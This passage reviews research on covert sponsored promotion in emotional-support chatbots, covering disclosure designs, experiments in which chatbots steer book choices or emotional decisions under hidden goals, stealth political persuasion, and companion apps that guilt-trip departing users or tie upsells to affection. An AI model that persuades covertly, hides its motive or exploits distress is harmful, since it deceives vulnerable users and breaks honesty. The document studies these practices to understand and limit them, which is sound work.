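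This design is weak because the model might leave out the disclosure or turn it into part of the pitch. "I only work with brands I'd trust with a friend" mentions a commercial relationship but uses it as a reason to buy. An operator could avoid this by having separate software insert a fixed sentence that the model cannot change, such as "A company paid for the next suggestion".

Repeating the disclosure with each advert helps users who missed or forgot an earlier one, and it shows which suggestions are sponsored. A single notice at the start of a months-long companionship would do neither. But repeating a label isn't enough if it is easy to overlook. The Michigan label appeared with every reply that contained an advert, so many of the people who missed it probably had several chances to see it. Users may also learn to ignore a notice that always looks the same.

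None of these studies compared the three designs directly or tested them on people who were upset. The evidence suggests combining them, with a plainly worded notice immediately before each product mention and a spoken version in voice chats.

Users should see the notice without having to click, since only two people in the Michigan study clicked. Research by the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator, found that most people were generally comfortable with advertisers putting important details one click away, but cared more about seeing them upfront for certain products, including subscriptions and medical products or services. Those categories would cover many things a chatbot might recommend to someone who is struggling, such as a paid meditation app or an upgrade to the companion itself.

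## How far hidden promotion changes what people choose

When people were choosing a free book, a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books nearly tripled the share who picked one, compared with a search page that listed sponsored books first. An eight-week experiment with covert political messages found a far smaller effect. The evidence on conversations about feelings is indirect.

### One book in five

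In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book, though logistical problems later forced the researchers to pay them its price instead. Software picked one in five of the displayed books at random to treat as sponsored. Sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

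About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One version was an ordinary search page, and the other four were chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot user to one of five models, three American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Extra sponsored choices per 100 people, compared with search | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
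|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | – | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 4 | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 39 | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 33 | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 18 | 14.6% | 9.5% |

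Detection accuracy is an average score across all participants, not the percentage who noticed the promotion. Participants who reported bias named the books they thought the chatbot had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the 17.9% detection accuracy. Most participants didn't notice the promotion, but those who did could usually identify what the chatbot was promoting.

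Of every 100 people who used the persuading chatbot, 61 chose a sponsored book. About 22 would have done so with the search page, so the chatbot accounts for the other 39 choices, nearly two in three. Moving from the search page to a neutral chatbot made little difference, and the 4 extra choices in the second row could be due to chance. Compared with the neutral chatbot, persuasion added 34 sponsored choices per 100 and concealed persuasion added 14.

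The five models did not differ significantly, though with only about 80 people per model in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. In the flight-booking tests by Wu, Liu and colleagues, by contrast, models varied widely in how often they favoured a sponsor. The system prompt in those tests only asked the models to favour the sponsor, whereas here it told them to persuade. A model's tendency to avoid promoting products may have little effect once an operator directly instructs it to promote them.

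### Harder to notice, but weaker

Instructing the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced the share of people who reported bias to about the level for the search page. But sponsored choices also fell by a third, because some techniques that sell a book, such as putting a long, glowing description beside a curt one, also make the promotion easier to notice.

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven such techniques and had three language models look for them in every book description. They counted a technique only when all three models agreed. The table compares descriptions of sponsored books with those of the other books.

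| Difference between sponsored and other books | Persuading chatbot | Persuading chatbot that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Said the book suited this reader's tastes | 65 points more often | 33 points more often |
| Added caveats or warnings | 55 points less often | 38 points less often |
| Gave only a flat, minimal description | 42 points less often | 8 points less often |
| Length of the description | 67 words longer | 29 words longer |

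When the chatbot made no effort to hide its promotion, it almost always used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books. It also often gave them plausible praise that nobody could check against the catalogue, but it rarely made outright false claims.

The techniques most closely linked to readers choosing the sponsored book were those that made rival books look worse. Other things being equal, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to every rival and none to the sponsored book than when there was no such imbalance. The figure was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for claims of personal fit. These links may not be causal, because the models chose their own techniques in each conversation. For example, the chatbot might have given more caveats to undecided readers, who might also have been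 easier to sway.

If the pattern holds in supportive conversations, a chatbot could sell Pearlby, the fictional whitening strips, without praising them much. It could say that talking to the friend "might help a little" and then explain in detail how the strips would suit someone with a wedding coming up. Both remarks could be true, but the user would hear little enthusiasm for talking to the friend, which is free.

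Whether an operator gains from hiding its persuasion depends on how much it loses when users notice. Concealment reduced sponsored choices by 20.5 per 100 people and the number of people who noticed by 7.7. Hiding is therefore worthwhile only if the operator loses at least as much from each person who notices as it earns from 2.7 sponsored choices. If every choice led to the sale of a $7.40 book with a 10% commission, that threshold would be about $2. An operator that charges $9.99 a month would lose an average of $2 per person who noticed if one in five of them cancelled for a month. Companion apps with paying subscribers may therefore have more reason to hide their persuasion than a shop does.

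### What the warning and labels changed

People in the labelled group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and then saw "Sponsored" beside each of those books. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without labels. That difference could be due to chance, but the labels may still have had an effect, since the results are compatible with anything from 15 fewer sponsored choices per 100 people to 4 more. The labelled and concealed groups took part about two weeks after the others, which makes comparisons with the earlier groups slightly less reliable.

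Six in ten people in the labelled group reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. The models sometimes made the problem worse by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Other experiments on disclosure had different results, perhaps because they disclosed different things. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited 2,800 people to discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Warning labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. By contrast, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive on policy issues, and that 79% of those who saw the disclosure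 remembered it afterwards.

The largest effect comes from a much more intrusive design. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics during the conversation, highlighted the wording and explained what hidden motive it could serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the explanations. With only a "Sponsored" label, readers can see which book earns money, but not that the chatbot has just talked down the other four. However, software that explained this to users of a commercial chatbot would have to infer the operator's motive from the conversation, or rely on the operator to reveal it.

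### Whether people wanted what they chose

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had only gone along with a sales pitch should have been more likely to take the money.

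The equal rates suggest that people who had been talked into a book valued it about as much as other people valued theirs. But neither group valued the books highly. Almost two in three people gave up the book they had just picked for $1, and in a pilot nearly everyone did for $2. It is easier to redirect people between things they barely want than to change a choice they care about.

The test also allows a rough estimate closer to real purchases. If people who chose sponsored books kept them as often as everyone else in their group, 23 of every 100 users of the persuading chatbot gave up a dollar for a sponsored book (61.2% × 37.6%), compared with 7 of every 100 users of the search page (22.4% × 33.1%). Even this small price would cut the extra sponsored choices per 100 users from 39 to about 16, and from 18 to about 8 for concealed persuasion.

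The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, by 3 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1 point with the search page. These shares include people who had already taken the dollar, so the drop was larger among those who had kept a book. With the persuading chatbot, most of the roughly 152 people who had kept a book did so again, but 26 of them (17%) now took the dollar, while 5 people switched the other way.

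The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels throughout, so they must have learned something from the explanation at the end that they had not learned from the labels. As in the Michigan experiment, satisfaction scores did not reflect the problem. People rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the neutral and the persuading chatbot, and 3.85 with the search page.

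### Hidden motives in financial and emotional decisions

People's choices of books reveal little about how they decide when they are upset. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to that situation. In the study, 233 people each discussed three invented problems with GPT-4o. Half the participants got financial problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss supplement. The rest got emotional ones: insecurity about their looks, a quarrel with a close friend, and a boss who constantly criticised them.

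Every problem came with four possible answers, one good and three harmful. Participants rated all four, exchanged at least ten messages with a chatbot, and rated the answers again. A neutral chatbot tried to help them find the most suitable answer. A manipulative one was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful answer, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and nothing for the good one. A third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

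| Chatbot | Financial decisions that changed for the worse | Emotional decisions that changed for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and a list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

A decision counted as worse if the person's favourite answer changed from the good one to a harmful one, or from one harmful answer to another. A goal alone had as much effect as a goal with the list of tactics, so an operator would not need expertise in psychology. The figures in the table come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures.

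The hidden goal had nearly the same effect on emotional decisions as on financial ones. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it made 33 more decisions per 100 get worse in the financial half and 30 more in the emotional half. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were harder to manipulate in emotional matters because fewer of those decisions got worse overall, but fewer also got worse with the neutral chatbot. People may also have been less suspicious in the emotional half. When the researchers asked for general impressions of the chatbot that had the list of tactics, 11 of 38 people with financial problems mentioned signs of influence, compared with 4 of 41 with emotional ones. These groups are too small to establish whether suspicion really differed.

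One scenario in the emotional half of the study dealt with low self-esteem. The invented user felt insecure about their appearance and kept comparing themselves with others, much like the user with the wedding photos. The manipulative chatbot had no product to sell and instead promoted distraction, such as watching favourite shows until the feeling passed. The answer that the researchers counted as best included learning how to improve one's appearance, and a sponsor of whitening strips could easily fit its product into that advice.

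Sabour and colleagues measured participants' self-esteem with a standard questionnaire. Lower scores predicted worse decisions in the financial half of the trial but not in the emotional half. Even the financial link may be due to chance. The analysis covered 27 personal and situational factors, about one of which would be expected to pass the usual statistical test by luck, and self-esteem was the only one that did. The researchers had also excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, for their protection. The trial shows that hidden goals can sway decisions about emotional problems, but it doesn't establish whether people with low self-esteem are easier to sway when they are upset.

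### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

Both experiments guaranteed the chatbot an opportunity to influence people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that depended on a suitable moment arising. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for everyday tasks. After four ordinary weeks, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same policy.

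The eight weeks moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The eight weeks did produce a shift on a more sensitive three-question scale, but it was only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to give it more openings. But rarity explains only part of the difference. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had seen the arguments, the estimated effect doubled but was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words about the policy per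 conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Even though the promotion was restrained, people who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, but they did not use it any less during the experiment.

A side experiment in the same study is more relevant to product recommendations. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. This shifted opinions roughly five times as far as the eight weeks on basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion seems to work much better when the conversation is already about the subject being promoted.

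### Why a purchase may be easier to influence than a belief

The book shoppers had come to choose a book, so every conversation gave the chatbot an opening. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

extra sponsored choices per 100 conversations = share of conversations with an opening × extra choices per 100 openings

Concealed book promotion led to 18 extra choices per 100 conversations. The same effect would produce 0.6 extra choices per 100 conversations if only 3.4% of them offered an opening for promotion, as with basic income, and 9 if half of them did. Emotional-support chatbots may be closer to the second case, because for almost any worry there is a product that claims to help. However, 18 is probably too high for people who did not come to choose anything.

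A reader looking for a novel also usually has no settled view of the five on the screen, whereas most of the political participants already had an opinion and the chatbot argued against it. The seller gets the money even if the buyer's enthusiasm soon fades, but a change of opinion has to last until somebody measures it. Velez and colleagues saw a larger shift among people who had an opportunity to discuss basic income in the last day before the final survey, which would fit with an effect that fades. They caution that people's own behaviour determined who was in that group, so the comparison isn't a fair experiment.

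People may agree with a chatbot and still not want to spend money. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mentions a UK AI Security Institute study in which chatbots got people to give more real money to charity, so chatbots can influence what people do with their money. But Tadepalli mainly argues that the striking results of persuasion studies have not appeared outside those studies, and the same could be true of selling.

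Finally, a small effect can be worth more to a seller than to a campaigner. An extra vote per 100 people changes the result only if the election is close, but a chatbot's operator earns commission on every extra sale. If promotion adds one sale per 100 recommendations, that is 10,000 extra sales per million.

### From choosing a book to asking for comfort

Searches of recent preprints turned up no experiment that put a sponsored product into a real emotional-support conversation and measured what the user chose, although marketing or medical journals may contain one.

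The closest study to this topic is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden motive. One question came from a user who felt lonely and had nobody to talk to, and the harmful motive was to make the user more dependent on the chatbot. Another question was whether mental-health apps help people. The motive there was commercial, and the researchers measured whether participants came to believe that paid tools generally work better than free ones. The lonely user and the sales motive therefore appeared in separate conversations, and the study measured beliefs rather than purchases.

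Other research is related but does not measure how far hidden promotion changes what people choose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, covers nine studies of 10,101 people in total, on public policy, finance and health. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines companion apps that make emotional appeals when users say goodbye, to keep them chatting.

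The existing results suggest that if an operator told a chatbot to promote Pearlby to people who felt bad about their looks, more of them would probably choose it than if the chatbot didn't mention it, and most would not realise that the chatbot was promoting it. Instructions to persuade worked with all five models in the book experiment, and chatbots with hidden goals swayed people's decisions about emotional problems in Sabour and colleagues' trial.

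Existing studies from other settings do not support a prediction of how much hidden promotion in emotional-support chatbots changes what people choose. Some differences between those settings and emotional-support chats would make the effect larger and others smaller, and no study has measured their combined effect.

| How a supportive conversation differs from the book experiment | Probable effect on sponsored choices |
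|---|---|
| The user has not come to choose a product | Fewer |
| The user would spend their own money | Fewer |
| The chatbot knows what the user is worried about | More |
| The operator can match the sponsor to the worry, not pick one at random | More |
| The user may have talked to the chatbot for months | More if trust has grown, fewer if suspicion has |
| The chatbot may mention only one product | Unclear: there is no rival to compare, but the user can ignore it |

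Researchers could test the effect of hidden promotion directly by recruiting people with an ordinary worry, giving them a few dollars to spend or keep, and varying only the sponsor's instructions. If 5% bought the product without promotion and 10% with it, about 430 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, which is close to the group size in the book experiment. The ethics would be harder than finding enough participants, because the people whose reactions matter most are the ones Sabour and colleagues screened out.

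Such a test would also measure a different kind of loss. Everyone in the book experiment picked a book, and the sponsored books were as good as the rest on average, so a reader steered by the chatbot usually got a novel of about the same quality. The user with the wedding photos was not shopping for anything, so steering them to Pearlby would lead to a purchase they would not otherwise have made.

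## Harm to people who are lonely, distressed or low in self-esteem

Covert promotion may lead someone to buy a box of whitening strips they don't need, which is a small loss. Whether it harms vulnerable people more seriously is still mostly a matter of argument. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) screened 3,137 articles and included 119. Only two of these raised the possibility that companies would use what people confide to sell them things, and both were conceptual papers with no data. That is very few, even though a search for harm to mental health could miss studies of wasted money.

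The evidence on related practices varies in strength. Researchers and regulators have documented some practices in products on the market. Experiments and surveys have shown some effects, usually in volunteers who were not especially lonely or distressed. The remaining claims rest on arguments about what would probably happen.

### Companion apps that plead with users to stay

The best-documented commercial use of caring language is in companion apps' replies to users who say they are leaving, and it does not involve outside products. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues held 200 short conversations on each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages, and the real apps replied. After four exchanges, the simulated user said they were leaving, and the researchers classified the app's answer.

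On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 answers contained what the researchers call emotional manipulation, such as a guilt trip or a hint of something exciting still to come. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. It is run by a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one.

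About a third of the manipulative answers only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might say innocently. Without those answers, the rate of manipulation across the five apps would be about 25%.

It is hard to tell how much of this the operators intended. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas suggested that companies may not know about the specific tactics. But they often tune their apps to be as engaging as possible, and the models learn whatever keeps people using the app.

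The researchers then tested five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary or a manipulative farewell. In another, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using it.

| The companion's answer to "goodbye" | Messages the user sent afterwards | Extra time in the chat | Inclination to quit the app |
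|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

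The chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say kept people talking most effectively and carried no detectable penalty, so an operator that watched only for complaints would have no reason to remove it. People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more, and the researchers attribute the extra time after the hint to curiosity. They also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after one of the five tactics. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered the chatbot politely, some of them reassuring it as they left.

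Users can see a plea to stay, but the motive behind covert promotion is hidden. The plea is also for time and attention rather than a purchase, although most of these apps earn more when people stay longer. The audit shows that companion apps on the market already produce affectionate language at a moment when it is worth money to the operator.

The experiments do not establish that lonely people find it harder to leave, because the researchers recruited from the general population. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that attached users should find leaving harder, because someone who leaves a companion that appears upset both gives up a source of comfort and abandons a character that seems to need them. The experiment offers little support for this so far. Of the five messages, the neediest kept people for the shortest time, and guilt explained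 none of the effect. But guilt may take longer than 15 minutes to develop, and nobody has yet tested long-standing users.

### Upgrades sold through the relationship

In January 2025, three American campaign groups filed a complaint about Replika with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) reports their allegation that the companion sends a blurred "romantic" picture, which brings up an offer of the paid version when the user taps it. The groups also allege that it suggests upgrading during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation. Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment. The complaint is a request for an investigation and does not by itself prove anything about the timing of the messages.

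Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues found related practices in an independent audit, *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), for which they recorded themselves using Replika, Nomi, Paradot, Linky and HiWaifu in November 2025. Replika displayed the user's companion behind its subscription screens, and the companion expressed pleasure when the user bought things for it. Paradot announced that the character was forming memories of the user, then showed an upgrade offer to anyone who tried to view those memories. All five apps delayed or obscured information about what cost money and used an in-app currency, which makes it harder to keep track of real spending.

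When the researchers wrote that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's character asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats". These were single replies to testers who had just signed up. They fit the pattern in the goodbye study, but a brief walk-through could not check the complaint's most serious claim, that Replika times its offers to emotional moments.

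Longer relationships with chatbots can lead to worse harm. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults, one of whom had a companion chatbot that threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

All of these are upsells or attempts to keep a customer, so the user can work out who gets the money. A covert mention of Pearlby would hide that too. But whitening strips are a single purchase, while someone who pays to keep a companion happy may face the same appeal again next month.

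### Information about distress as advertising data

In 2023, the FTC reached a settlement with BetterHelp, an online service that connects clients with human therapists. The agency alleged that BetterHelp promised to keep people's health information private, then gave their email addresses and intake questionnaire answers to companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. The order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for refunds and banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

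BetterHelp advertised its own counselling on other companies' platforms to find new customers. The FTC did not accuse BetterHelp's therapists of recommending sponsored products to clients. The case is therefore an example of a company using confided information for marketing, but not of promotion within a supportive conversation.

In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked document in which Facebook staff described to an advertiser how the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless", or needed a confidence boost. Facebook called the report misleading. It said that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target adverts. It also admitted that the work had not gone through its usual research review. The document is evidence that Facebook saw commercial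 value in knowing when young people felt low, but it doesn't show that anyone bought adverts aimed at those moments.

Gross and van Kolfschooten, in *Advertising to the distressed*, fear that chatbots will make it routine to target adverts at distressed people. They say a user who admits to feeling anxious or lonely may unknowingly create a profile that labels them "easily deflated" or receptive to emotional messages. Someone who mentions insomnia might then see adverts for sleep supplements or expensive therapy apps, and someone who talks about their body might see adverts for cosmetic procedures and weight-loss programmes. They add that the adverts could worsen the problem that brought the person to the chatbot.

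Gross and van Kolfschooten's argument depends on chatbots being able to infer users' vulnerabilities and on companies using those inferences for advertising. The first is feasible, since the University of Michigan's advertising chatbot has already built profiles from ordinary conversations. The second is less certain. Gross and van Kolfschooten rely on companies' privacy policies, but the ChatGPT passage they quote lists vendors and service providers without mentioning advertisers, while Character.AI's policy does mention tailored advertising. Even then, a policy only shows what a company reserves the right to do, not whether it has labelled anyone "easily deflated".

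Stricter privacy rules might not prevent the harm either, because an operator can match a sponsor to a user's insecurity within its own systems, without telling the sponsor who the user is.

### Whether insecure people are easier to sell to

People sometimes buy things to feel better about themselves. *The Compensatory Consumer Behavior Model* (Mandel, Rucker and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on self-discrepancies, the gaps between how people see themselves and how they would like to. It calls a purchase "compensatory" when the buyer wants to narrow such a gap or make up for it. For the user with the wedding photos, the gap concerns their looks.

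People can respond to a threat to their self-image by buying something that addresses the problem directly. In an experiment by Park and Maner, people whose appearance the researchers had called into question became interested in shopping for clothes that would make them look better. People can also buy a symbol of a quality they feel they lack. When Gao, Wheeler and Shiv made some participants feel less sure of their intelligence, those participants were more likely to choose a fountain pen over a sweet. Coleman, Williams and Morales (2019), in *Identity threats, compensatory consumption, and working memory capacity*, likewise found that people who feel that part of their identity is threatened think more highly of products connected with it.

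The review also reports Kim and Gal's finding that people who felt they lacked power or intelligence wanted products that promised to fix the problem, such as a book called *Power and Influence for Dummies*, only after an exercise in self-acceptance. The exercise separated their worth from the shortcoming. A comforting reply does something similar when it tells the user that their friend wants them at the wedding whatever they look like. If the finding applies to chatbots, this reassurance could make the whitening strips more appealing when the chatbot mentions them afterwards.

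These experiments lowered people's self-esteem for a few minutes but did not compare people whose self-esteem is generally low with everyone else. In the meta-analysis *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, Rhodes and Wood (1992) found that people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem, so the usual assumption that people with low self-esteem are the easiest to influence seems to be wrong.

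Their explanation builds on an older idea of the psychologist William McGuire, that a message has to get through two stages:

chance of influence = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it

People with low self-esteem tend to yield more readily to a message than people with high self-esteem but take in less of it, perhaps because they are withdrawn or preoccupied. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column shows what would happen if everyone took in the message equally well.

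| Self-esteem | Takes it in | Yields | Influenced | Influenced if 90% take it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 70% | 28% | 63% |
| Middling | 70% | 60% | 42% | 54% |
| High | 90% | 30% | 27% | 27% |

A chatbot's suggestion is short, arrives privately and answers something the user has just written. It may therefore be easier to take in than the messages in older persuasion research. If so, people with low self-esteem could be the easiest to influence after all. Nobody has tested this, and the weak results on self-esteem in Sabour and colleagues' trial of hidden motives do not settle it.

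Knowing what a person feels insecure about today is probably more useful to an operator than knowing whether they have low self-esteem in general. A confident person who hates how their teeth look in one photo may be a better prospect for Pearlby than someone with low self-esteem who has never thought about their teeth.

### Loneliness and spending

Research on loneliness and spending mostly deals with social exclusion, which experimenters can create quickly. Mandel and colleagues cite several studies in which people who felt left out became more likely to buy products that signal status or group membership. Lee and Shrum found that people who had been ignored favoured showy products that would get them noticed, while people who had been openly rejected gave more to charity. Brief exclusion is very different from long-term loneliness, so these results support only the modest claim that feeling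 excluded can change what people buy, and not always to a seller's benefit.

Dating services are a documented case of selling to people who want company. Some have sent notifications like "someone likes you" to bring people back or persuade them to subscribe. Chen and Hiniker report that Match Group, which used this tactic, is now under a permanent FTC order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. Like Replika's upgrades, these notifications sold the company's own service. They exploited the hope of meeting a person, perhaps a stronger motive than any product could appeal to.

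Lonely people may also see more promotion because they use chatbots more. Diel and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions, and other studies that linked problematic use to low self-esteem. Most of this research measured people only once, so it cannot show which came first. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

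If unhappy people generally use chatbots more than others do, they could lose more to covert promotion without being any easier to persuade. Suppose a chatbot mentions a sponsor in one conversation out of 50, and one mention in 100 leads to a purchase. Someone who has two conversations a week would buy something this way about once in 48 years, while someone who has ten a day would do so about once every 16 months.

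### What a user could lose

The table sorts five possible harms by the closest evidence for each. The right-hand column contains the step that would connect that evidence to covert promotion in a supportive conversation.

| Harm | Documented in products | Shown in experiments or surveys | Still only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted money | Companion apps obscure what costs money | Chatbots steer shoppers to sponsored books | Distressed users buy things that don't help them |
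| A worse self-image | Nothing close | Idealised models in adverts can lower viewers' self-esteem | A suggested product confirms a flaw |
| Delayed care | Nothing close | Nothing close | A product takes the place of a doctor or counsellor |
| Unsuitable remedies | Harmful chatbot advice on eating, with no known sponsor | Models suggest payday lenders to people short of rent | Sponsors make bad remedies more common |
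| Less trust in later help | Nothing close | Openly manipulative messages make people want to quit an app | The distrust spreads to people and services that could help |

The earlier whitening-strip example gives an idea of the scale of financial harm. An unpaid chatbot suggested strips to 20 people in 100, 5 of them mistakenly, while a sponsored one suggested them to all 100, 80 of them mistakenly. Suppose that one in ten people who get the suggestion spends $30, whether or not the strips would help. With the unpaid chatbot, the group wastes $15 on average. With the sponsored one, ten people buy and eight of them get no benefit, so the group wastes $240. The operator earns $90 at a 30% commission, and hardly anyone would complain because each person loses only $30.

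Mandel and colleagues cite research by Richins in which pictures of thin models in adverts lowered viewers' self-esteem, and later work in which such pictures widened the gap between people's actual and ideal selves. A chatbot that answers "I look awful in every photo" by recommending whitening strips appears to agree about that user in particular, whereas a poster addresses everyone who passes it. The user may also give the chatbot's reply more weight than a poster because the chatbot has just been sympathetic.

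Buying the strips might then make the user feel better, since the same review finds that a purchase can ease the discomfort of a self-discrepancy. But the discomfort can also lead people to brood on the shortcoming, and a 14-day course of strips is a daily reminder of it. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

Of these harms, delayed care has the least evidence. Two articles covered by Diel and colleagues' review warn that a chatbot's simulated empathy can make users overestimate what it can do for them. A sponsored product could add to this by giving them something to try. Someone whose sleeplessness comes from depression might use a meditation app for a month before seeing a doctor because they feel they are already dealing with the problem.

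Promoting a product to a distressed user delays treatment only if the user would otherwise have gone to the doctor. In the English school survey, nearly all the pupils who turned to chatbots for support were getting help elsewhere too. An adult who can't afford treatment may not have seen a doctor anyway. The harm is most likely among people who could get help but are hesitating.

An unsuitable remedy can do harm even if it doesn't delay other help. A weight-loss programme is reasonable for some people but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and either might begin by telling the chatbot that they hate how they look. Diel and colleagues' review includes a case in which a chatbot promoted disordered eating to teenagers, and an analysis of patients' conversations that found a risk of harmful replies. Nothing suggests that a sponsor was involved, so chatbots can evidently make this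 mistake without one. A sponsor would give the operator a reason not to look hard for it.

Of the 29 studies in the review on using chatbots for mental-health support, 18 gave chatbots test questions and judged the answers. These studies show that bad answers occur, but not how real users react to them or how often they injure anyone. The only survey among the 29 suggested that harmful content is rare for regular users.

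Finally, a user may discover the payment later, and Friestad and Wright's change of meaning would then affect the whole conversation. The user might decide that the line about the friend who wants them at the wedding was part of the pitch, even though the model could have written it without a sponsor. In the goodbye experiments, people were much more inclined to leave the app and warn others about it when the companion claimed to exist only for them.

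Leaving a manipulative app is sensible, but the person is harmed if they also conclude that anyone who offers sympathy wants something, and so don't call a helpline or talk to a counsellor. Some of the Michigan participants felt tricked by chatbot adverts, but it is a guess that this feeling leads to the wider distrust.

### What users gain

Talking to chatbots does help some people. De Freitas reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. The relief was still there after a week of daily use but did not build up from day to day. In another study, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. In one survey, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped keep them from suicide,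 which would matter a great deal even if only some of them were right.

A relevant product can also help. Levav, one of Mandel's co-authors, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that wanting to compensate for a shortcoming is natural and wanting to feel good about oneself is healthy. Somebody who sleeps badly may be glad to hear about blackout curtains. If a chatbot refused to name any product in a personal conversation, its users would avoid some bad purchases but also miss some good ones. This is a good reason to allow useful suggestions, but they would help users just as much if they were labelled as advertising or if nobody had paid for them.

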